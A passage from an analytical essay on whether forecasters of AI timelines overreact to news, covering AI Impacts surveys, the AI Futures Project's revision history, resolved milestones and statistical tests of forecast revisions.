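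The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares its surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023. Many participants estimated when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the surveys call high-level machine intelligence. A smaller group estimated when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation, which the surveys call full automation of labour. Both questions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Each participant gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

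| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In surveys of researchers, the date by which they gave machine intelligence a 50% chance hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, while the equivalent date for full automation moved 26 years later. Over the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date for machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Nearer forecasts moved much less. The surveys also covered 32 specific tasks, most of which researchers expected AI to manage within about ten years. The dates for these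 tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast wait for machine intelligence fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93. Each wait shrank by roughly 35%. The most distant date moved by the most years and reversed direction, which looks like overreaction that grows with the horizon, but the difference mostly disappears when the moves are expressed as ratios. Researchers who had decided that AI was progressing about one and a half times as fast as they had thought would shorten every wait by a third. The nearer tasks may have moved a little less than that. A nine-year wait should have shrunk to about six years, but it would be about seven if the forecast date moved only one year earlier.

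The dates for full automation are hard to take at face value. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet researchers forecast the two about seventy years apart, and Grace and colleagues do not know why.

### How much wording and sampling move the dates

Half of the participants named the years by which they thought AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the milestone. The other half gave the chance that AI would reach it within set numbers of years. In 2023, the first group put machine intelligence 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. That gap is larger than the whole revision since 2022, but the difference in wording cannot explain the revision, because both surveys combined the two wordings. Even the later 2023 answer was sooner than the combined 2022 answer.

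In 2023 AI Impacts also contacted researchers from six conferences and journals instead of two, but those from the original two gave very similar answers. Still, who responds can matter. Participants who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the others. In the 2018 survey behind *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the conference that respondents attended made a significant difference to every forecast.

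Surveying the same people again avoids this problem. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey from late 2019 that included some of the 2016 participants. Their combined forecast for the arrival of machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small to rule out chance. New participants put it at 2060.

Chance could also explain why the forecast date for full automation moved later and then earlier. Only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. Among participants who named years, Grace and colleagues estimated a shift of 38 years from 2022 to 2023, with a margin of error from 13 to 62, using a method that sets aside extreme answers. The earlier 26-year move came from smaller samples, so it is even less certain. If the 2022 date was too late by chance, it would have exaggerated both revisions, in opposite directions. Noise can look like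 overreaction in these surveys, as it can in the economic data.

Some distant forecasts did not change. In all three surveys, the median participant gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty years. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, which can keep a median from changing. But if researchers had merely been overreacting to the news of 2023, they would probably have raised these figures too.

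### An expert panel and two individual forecasters

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first three surveys, and the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050. The Institute's definition of AGI requires a system that can outperform a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

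The 2050 date applies only if the panel eventually agrees. Someone who held both median views would give just a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, so their overall median would be later. The question is also about what panelists will say, which may differ from what is true. Readers objected that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) had presented a similar result as a plain probability, and the Institute changed the wording.

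A much longer series of revisions comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Some of their earliest figures come from Metaculus, a website where people post and update forecasts. Kokotajlo's forecast there in 2018 was a 30% chance that machines would match humans by 2040, which he had raised to 40% by early 2020. Those probabilities suggest medians of very roughly 2070 and 2050. In 2020, Lifland's median on Metaculus for "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone, was 2041.

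The table gives their median dates for AGI. Most come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026. The project now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but some of the older figures are based on other definitions.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
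| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| First seven months of 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
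| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Some of these revisions came from changes to the forecasting models rather than from news about AI. In July 2025, Lifland moved the forecast later, partly because the project had found errors in its model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Much of that change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

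The April 2026 revision, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), responded more directly to events. The last row of the table applies its shift of about 1.5 years. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, and now estimated 4 to 4.5 months.

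Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers. He cut the required task length from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was so impressive. This resembles the experiments in which people let the latest value shift their estimate of the long-run mean. A strong new model is good evidence about current progress but weaker evidence about how much is needed. The change could still be justified if the model showed that AI can do the job without mastering such long tasks.

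In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They also made clear that their forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. Some of their older forecasts had not clearly made that assumption, so differences between their forecasts from before and after August partly reflect a change in the question.

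The largest recent revision came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gives a 35–65% chance of AGI, by its own definition, before 2028.

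### Two tests that need no outcome

A rational forecaster's revisions should not predict that forecaster's later revisions. Using the approach of Nordhaus, this can be tested by fitting a line through successive revisions of the same forecast:

next revision = a + b × current revision + residual

Revisions tend to continue in the same direction when b is positive, which suggests underreaction, and to reverse when b is negative, which suggests overreaction.

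By this test, the two forecasters look more like underreactors. Including the August and November 2026 updates, each revised the date ten or eleven times but changed direction only twice. Both moved the date earlier until the start of 2025 or slightly after, then later until around the end of that year, then earlier again. If each revision's direction were a coin toss, eleven revisions would include two or fewer reversals only about 5% of the time.

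Lifland's forecast is the clearest case. It moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. Lifland had deliberately started with a late date, partly to correct for bias, reasoning that people drawn to AI safety tend to believe AI is coming soon. Kokotajlo's forecast moved in both directions after November 2020, from 2030 to 2027, back to the end of 2030, and then earlier again, so much of the movement cancelled out.

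The two records are not independent, because Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and see the same evidence. Median dates are also hard to test, because a rational forecaster's date tends to drift later as long as advanced AI has not arrived. That drift could explain part of the run of revisions to later dates in 2025, but not the runs of revisions to earlier dates.

Probabilities for a fixed date avoid that drift. In the movement test of Augenblick and Rabin, a rational forecaster's squared changes in probability should add up, on average, to the fall in uncertainty. Suppose someone's probability that AI will match humans by 2040 goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then to 0.3, then to 0.6:

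movement = 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.22

fall in uncertainty = (0.2 × 0.8) − (0.6 × 0.4) = −0.08

excess movement = 0.22 − (−0.08) = 0.30

This person changed their mind a great deal and ended up less certain than at the start. If many people's forecasts of many events looked like this, those people would be overreacting.

A single forecast path is weak evidence of overreaction, because a rational forecaster's movement equals the fall in uncertainty only on average. For example, a rational forecaster at 0.2 might be waiting for a result that has a 40% chance of raising the probability to 0.5 and a 60% chance of reducing it to zero. After this first step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is 0.18 if the probability rises and −0.12 if it drops to zero, which averages to zero when weighted by the chance of each result. The forecaster therefore has a 40% chance of showing excess movement without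 making any mistake.

Some algebra shows what the test detects. Each step contributes

(1 − 2 × old probability) × (new probability − old probability)

to the excess. A move in the direction of 50% adds to it and a move away from 50% reduces it. The test therefore picks up probabilities that were too extreme, much as β₂ does in Halperin and Mazlish's regression.

For AI timelines, the two tests can easily disagree. A probability that climbs from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 never reverses, so the first test suggests underreaction. But its excess movement is 0.18, which the second test counts as a sign of overreaction. With forecasts of many events, the disagreement would normally fade, because most events with a 10% chance do not happen and their probabilities fall to zero. AI timelines concern only one such event. Forecasts of it from a thousand researchers would not be a thousand separate tests,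 because the researchers all read much the same news.

### Whether the November 2026 revision went too far

The main reason for the November revision was a report by METR on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

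A rational forecaster should revise a lot after such a surprise, but how much depends on how reliable the measurement is. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more, and METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After the report, the forecaster should raise that 4% to 25%. Treating the reported figure as certain would be an overreaction. Augenblick and colleagues found that people tend to make too much of weak signals and too little of strong ones, so whether people overreact to this report depends largely on how strong a signal it is.

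When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched a speed-up of 1.7, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They did not rely on that date alone, but also extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated, which pointed to late 2027, and employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, which pointed to mid-2028. Both results support an earlier date than their previous one without depending on the 1.7 figure, although much of this evidence also comes from Anthropic.

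Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the new forecasts but worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the revisions were months late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. Both criticisms could be right, since people who ignore evidence for months may overshoot when they accept it. If the November revision was too large, the dates should tend to move later again in the next few updates. If it was late and still too small, they should keep moving earlier.

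### Milestones that have resolved

AI has already beaten several narrower forecasts by a wide margin. In 2023, participants in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the median forecast in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

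Participants in the 2023 survey also expected AI to take 22 years to routinely prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. That forecast had barely changed since 2022, while the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had moved 13 years earlier. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, although the survey's milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems itself.

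Todd compares several shorter-range forecasts with what happened:

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
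| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts were too low, and most other people's were even lower. But faster progress in general would produce all of these misses, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

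Todd explains that these early forecasts often fell about halfway between a continuation of the faster trend that began in 2024 and a return to the earlier, slower one. The faster trend continued. Pulling forecasts toward their old average improved them in the 89-country data, but here the average had changed. The halfway forecasts may still have been sensible in early 2025, when nobody knew which trend would last.

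Other forecasts were about right, or too early. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that a survey's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Half the survey's respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They later raised this to 75%, and to 70–90% in the August update.

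Forecasting a milestone much too late is an error of level, which is different from overreaction. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach a milestone in 2060. News then justifies moving the date to 2050, but the forecaster moves it to 2040, and AI reaches the milestone in 2026. The forecaster overreacted, moving twice as far as the news warranted, and was still 14 years too late. Someone who moved only to 2055 would have underreacted and been 29 years too late. In the regression of forecast errors on revisions, lateness shared by all forecasts changes the constant, as analysts' steady optimism does, while overreaction changes the slope.

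The forecasts for the famous mathematical problems show why one outcome is not enough to measure that slope. Between the two surveys, the forecast date moved about four years later, and AI then reached the milestone 28 years before the new date. A forecast that moves later and then proves too late fits the pattern of overreaction. But the earlier forecast was already 24 years too late, and the revision may only reflect a different sample of researchers.

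The resolved milestones are also a biased sample. Of the milestones that forecasters placed around 2050, only those that AI reached early have resolved by 2026. A fair comparison would also include milestones whose forecast dates have passed without AI reaching them.

A better test would use many questions that resolve soon, with forecasts from both before and after the same piece of news. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that comes close. It drew 421 respondents between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, a period in which OpenAI announced its o3 model. If people overreacted to the announcement, those who answered after it should have forecast more progress in 2025 than those who answered before, by a wider margin than the new evidence justified. Since different people answered before and after, researchers would also need to check that the two groups were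 otherwise alike.

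## What the findings imply for AI timelines decades long

Forecasts of distant outcomes tend to overreact to news, so forecasters whose AI timelines run to decades may need to revise them less when news arrives. But reaching that conclusion from the evidence requires treating a date as if it were a growth rate, assuming that surprises in AI progress fade, and applying evidence about the next ten years to the next thirty or forty. The conclusion is also of little use to forecasters who now expect advanced AI within three years.

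### Why distant dates should swing more

The simplest model of an AI timeline is a division:

years to arrival = remaining distance / pace

Suppose a forecaster thinks that forty years of progress remain at the current pace, then learns that the pace is really 20% faster. The forecast should fall by 6.7 years, to 33.3 years. A forecaster who thought that five years remained should respond to the same information by cutting only 0.8 years. Both revisions are correct, though the first is eight times as large as the second.

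Other news affects the two dates differently:

| News | A 40-year wait becomes | A 5-year wait becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off gain worth a year of progress | 39 | 4 |
| The pace is 20% faster for good | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| The pace is 20% slower for good | 50 | 6.3 |
| The pace will grow by 3% a year instead of staying constant | 26.4 | 4.7 |

If someone's estimate of the pace varies by 20% either way, their forecast will therefore vary between 33 and 50 years. In the last row, which is the most extreme, expecting slow, steady acceleration brings the near date forward by four months and the distant one by almost fourteen years.

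Large changes in forecasts of distant dates are therefore not evidence of bias, and comparing proportional changes doesn't fully solve the problem of identifying it. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected waits for two very different milestones shrank by about the same proportion between 2022 and 2023, as they should if researchers had concluded that progress was permanently faster. If they had concluded that progress would keep accelerating, the longer wait should have shrunk by a larger proportion.

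Real revisions often combine several kinds of news, as Kokotajlo's did in April 2026. Cutting the doubling time of task length from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the remaining wait by 27% if the doubling time stays constant. That takes ten months off a three-year wait and eight years off a thirty-year one. Lowering the required task length from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about half a year, no matter how long the wait is.

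### Whether a faster pace lasts

AI seems to keep most of its gains, since developers can build each model on the methods that worked for the last one. A series that keeps every gain has a persistence of 1. In experiments by Afrouzi and colleagues, people hardly overreacted to the latest value of such a series, but they did expect about a sixth of the latest change to repeat. If AI made a one-off gain worth a year of progress, a forecaster who expected a sixth of that gain to repeat every year would cut a forty-year wait to 33 years, when it should fall only to 39.

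Distant dates depend less on how capable AI is today than on its future pace, and the pace might have a long-run mean even if ability never falls. If the pace has a yearly persistence of 0.98, only 55% of a surprise survives after thirty years. The table shows how far a 20% speed-up should then move each date:

| Yearly persistence of the pace | Cut in a 40-year wait | Cut in a 5-year wait |
|---|---|---|
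| 1 | 6.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 0.98 | 5.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 0.9 | 2.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 0.8 | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |

A forecaster who treats every speed-up as permanent will get the five-year forecast roughly right in all four cases. The forty-year forecast will move 1.3 times as far as it should if persistence is 0.98, and more than three times as far if it is 0.9. So overreaction could grow with the horizon for AI timelines too, but its size depends on persistence, which nobody has measured over decades.

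The evidence so far counts against a quick return to the old pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of AI ability. The best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, and another to all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. A timeline should include both, but the jump should move every date earlier by the same number of years, while the steeper trend should move distant dates more than near ones.

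Epoch AI put the gain on its main index, which combines the results of many tests, at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If 6 points is normal and half of the extra pace disappears each year, the pace would have dropped below 9 points a year after eighteen months, and the trend line would have bent visibly. With a persistence of 0.98, the pace would still be 13.8, indistinguishable from 14. A few years of data can therefore rule out rapid fading, but they can't show whether a speed-up will last for forty years.

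They also can't show the shape of the long-run trend. Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, mainly by how well they predicted results within the next six months. Several accelerating curves did about as well as the pair of lines. Curves that nearly match over six months can give dates decades apart for a distant AI milestone. Most of the evidence also comes from mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and companies can easily train their models. The fourth measure allowed models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. It showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

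AI progress may also speed itself up, because AI now helps to build AI. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. Much of that period came after reasoning models arrived, so Anthropic's pace seems to have doubled from an already high level. This does not look like a return to the mean, since the pace would have risen twice in about two years.

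But the measurement is uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

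Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why such a speed-up might compound and why it might fade. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power and from better software. If each contributes half and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where computing power matters as much as labour, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times.

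Faster research then uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. AI's help must keep growing just to hold the new pace, and Cotra thinks researchers may already need to be about ten times as productive. The pace will rise further if that help grows fast enough, but if it levels off, progress should drift back toward the mean, the pace that computing power and human hiring can support.

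A speed-up can also have a temporary cause. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one strong result might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that companies could not sustain. Such a result should move every forecast date by about the same number of years, as a one-off gain does.

Anyone whose AI timeline is still decades long must think either that AI has most of the way to go or that its current pace won't last. A forecaster who expects the pace to slow should revise the timeline only a little on evidence that AI is moving fast this year, but a lot on evidence that the pace isn't slowing.

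### From ten years to several decades

The 89-country forecasts end at ten years, and so do the longest forecasts in the experiments if one period stands for a year. Overreaction was strongest at the longest horizon, but there is no good reason to extend that trend to forty years. In the model where people judge the long-run mean by the latest value, the excess response levels off as the horizon lengthens.

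Economic growth has an outcome every year, so forecasters can learn what is normal and researchers can check whether unusually high forecasts came true. But advanced AI will arrive at most once, and its arrival date has no normal value to return to.

There are few tests of forecasts over several decades. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives examples of old forecasts for the year 2000, including a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast was good, but population changes slowly, and most people alive in 2000 had been born by 1980. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy points out that the data needed to score others are no longer available.

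*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few systematic tests of long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, 47 forecasters in total estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 34 who took part in 1997 also forecast changes to national borders. These outcomes resemble the arrival of AI more than a growth rate does, because each is an event that may or may not happen by a given date.

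The table gives the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), and how far the average probability was above or below the actual frequency:

| Years ahead | Nuclear: squared error | Nuclear: bias (points) | Borders: squared error | Borders: bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | +2 | 0.06 | −3 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.07 | −1 |
| 25 | 0.07 | +6 | 0.15 | −3 |

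Errors grew with the horizon, but the forecasters did not generally expect too much change, since they predicted too many new nuclear powers but too few border changes. Their probabilities were also not much too extreme. Across all three horizons, stated probabilities typically differed from how often such events happened by about five percentage points. The gap should have been larger if the probabilities were as over-extreme as the ten-year economic forecasts, although 65% of the answers were zero, which leaves little to compare.

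Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the others even at 25 years, while specialists in border disputes had no advantage. For both subjects, averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years. At that horizon, a plain average also did slightly better than a more complex method for combining people's separate information, though the complex method did better at 5 and 10 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that disagreement at 25 years may be mostly noise. If the same is true of AI timelines, a reader should adjust any one person's distant forecast toward the group's average, whether or not that person overreacts.

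The forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too slowly as the period lengthened. A 10% chance every five years amounts to a 41% chance over 25 years, but most people who started at 10% or more gave longer-range answers below what this calculation implies. Someone with this habit who raised a five-year probability after news about AI might raise the 25-year probability too little, which would be underreaction. However, the calculation assumes a constant risk, and few people think the chance of advanced AI is the same every year.

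The study can't settle whether people overreact to news, because each forecaster answered only once. It is also small, with only three countries becoming declared nuclear powers. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country they assessed.

### Forecasts of one to three years

The economic forecasts provide almost no reason to discount a revision when the forecast date is as near as 2027, which Lifland and colleagues now give for a superhuman AI researcher. If a two-year forecast rises by half a standard deviation, the coefficient Halperin and Mazlish found for that horizon implies that the rise is too large by only 0.03 standard deviations.

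The evidence on long horizons might apply to the survey and panel forecasts that still put AI decades away. It might also apply to a short timeline, if the forecaster reached it through a series of large revisions to a long one. Kokotajlo's median, for example, was about 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by the end of 2020. Anyone who made that change was revising a fifty-year forecast, and would have had plenty of room to overreact.

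Asking for the probability that AI will arrive by a fixed year, such as 2040, avoids the problem because the target date doesn't change. It also shows how the forecast changes beyond its median. A person with a median of 2028 may still give a 20% chance to dates after 2045, and may also change that probability too much in response to news.

### One correction worked through

Suppose a forecast was one standard deviation above its usual level at the last survey and has now risen to 1.5. The revision is 0.5. With the coefficients for six to ten years, the formula from the 89-country study gives

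corrected forecast = 1.5 − 0.21 × 0.5 − 0.44 × 1.0 = 0.955

or about +0.96. Most of the correction comes from the previous forecast, which was already high, and only 0.105 from the latest revision. If the forecast had been steady at 1.0 before the news, its corrected value would have been 0.56, so the correction lets through 0.40 of the 0.50 rise at first. If the forecast then stays at 1.5 until the next survey, the corrected value slips to 0.84. In the end, a little over half of the original rise survives.

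These numbers describe errors in economic forecasts, so it would be a mistake to apply them to an AI timeline. The formula also needs a usual level and a standard deviation, and the three AI Impacts surveys are too few to estimate either.

The effect of discounting a forecast revision also depends on the units. Suppose news shortens a forecast from 40 years to 20, and a reader decides to accept half of the change. Halving the change in years gives 30 years. Halving the change in the implied pace of progress, so that the pace rises by 50% instead of doubling, gives 26.7. Halving the change on a logarithmic scale gives 28.3. Economic forecasters don't face this choice when they forecast growth rates, because the outcome is measured in the same units.

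### The case for correcting

Forecasters overreacted at long horizons when predicting national economies, company earnings and data series in laboratory experiments. Decades-long AI timelines share the features that seem to cause this overreaction. They depend heavily on a long-run pace of progress that nobody knows, striking new models draw attention to the latest progress, and forecasters wait years to learn whether they were right.

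Forecasts of AI timelines are also noisy. Answers in the AI Impacts surveys changed with the wording of the question. Pulling the forecasts toward an average should therefore make them more accurate even if forecasters don't overreact.

A mistaken revision can also do harm. Someone who leaves a long training course because a forecast moved from 2050 to 2035 can't easily go back if the forecast returns to 2050 a year later.

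### The case against correcting

The correction pulls a forecast toward the average of past forecasts, which has often been a poor guide for AI. When AI reached a milestone decades earlier than forecast, pulling the forecast toward even older ones would usually have made the error larger.

A blanket discount would also suppress news of a real change in the pace. Lifland and colleagues' model had given a very low probability to the speed-up they inferred from METR's report. When something so unlikely seems to happen, either the measurement or the model is wrong. If the model is wrong, forecasters should revise their forecasts by more than it implies. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but came to no strong conclusion.

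People who adjust their forecasts too little in response to real news can prepare too late. Suppose AI is 20 years away at the current pace of progress, but the pace then doubles permanently, so AI will arrive in ten years. Preparing for it takes nine years, and people start when their yearly forecast puts AI nine years away or less. Those who accept the news in full start after one year and finish just in time.

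A cautious forecaster accepts half of the change in pace at once and half of the remainder each year. The forecast wait for AI is 13.3 years at first, 10.3 after one year and 8.5 after two. Preparation starts at the two-year mark and finishes a year after AI arrives. Accepting the full change at once would have been correct, so the discount makes the forecaster underreact. The forecast date keeps moving earlier, and an observer could have predicted those revisions.

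If the speed-up had been an illusion, the person who believed it would have started preparing ten years too early. Which mistake is worse depends on what preparation costs and whether people can reverse it. That is a reason to start cheap preparations early. But if forecasters also report an earlier date than the evidence supports, to allow for the harm of being late, readers can't tell how likely an early arrival is.

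On balance, the evidence supports moving an individual's decades-long forecast partway toward the average of other well-informed forecasts made at the same time. It does not support moving everyone's forecast toward the dates people gave years ago, and it gives little reason to discount news about the next one to three years.

### Habits for revising a long timeline

Before changing a date, forecasters can write down the basis for their belief about the long-run pace of AI progress, such as ten years of test results, an argument about computing power or the performance of one recent model. If a new model changes that belief, they should be able to explain why it is evidence about the next thirty years and not only about this year.

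Forecasters can also list the reasons for each revision, as the AI Futures Project did in April 2026. It gave four: a new version of METR's measure, results from newly tested models, a faster estimated trend and a lower requirement for automating coding. Readers could accept the faster trend and reject the lower requirement. A list like this also shows whether a forecaster has counted the same evidence twice, once as faster progress and again as less progress still needed.

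A forecast is more useful if it states the assumed trend as well as the date. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that people disagreed strongly about how sharply the length of tasks AI can complete would accelerate as developers used more computing power and better methods, and that this disagreement could lead to vastly different predictions. They added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, partly to depend less on that assumption. If two methods give dates twenty years apart, the choice between them matters much more than a small revision to either.

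A forecaster can estimate one date assuming a speed-up lasts and another assuming it fades, rather than discounting all news by the same amount. Doubling the pace shortens a 40-year wait to 20 years if the change is permanent, but only to 35 years if the extra pace shrinks by a fifth each year. The forecaster can then assign a probability to each case and decide in advance what evidence would change it, such as whether the faster pace continues two years later.

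Looking at older data before making the new forecast may help too. In the experiments, people overreacted less after they had to click on a value from ten periods earlier. For AI, that could mean plotting progress over the past five years before reading about the latest model.

Finally, forecasters can record the probabilities they give for fixed years and check how those change. Someone whose revisions usually reverse should make smaller ones, and someone who keeps revising in the same direction should make larger ones. A single timeline provides too few revisions to judge this reliably, so it is better to include forecasts of many smaller AI milestones that resolve within a year or two.
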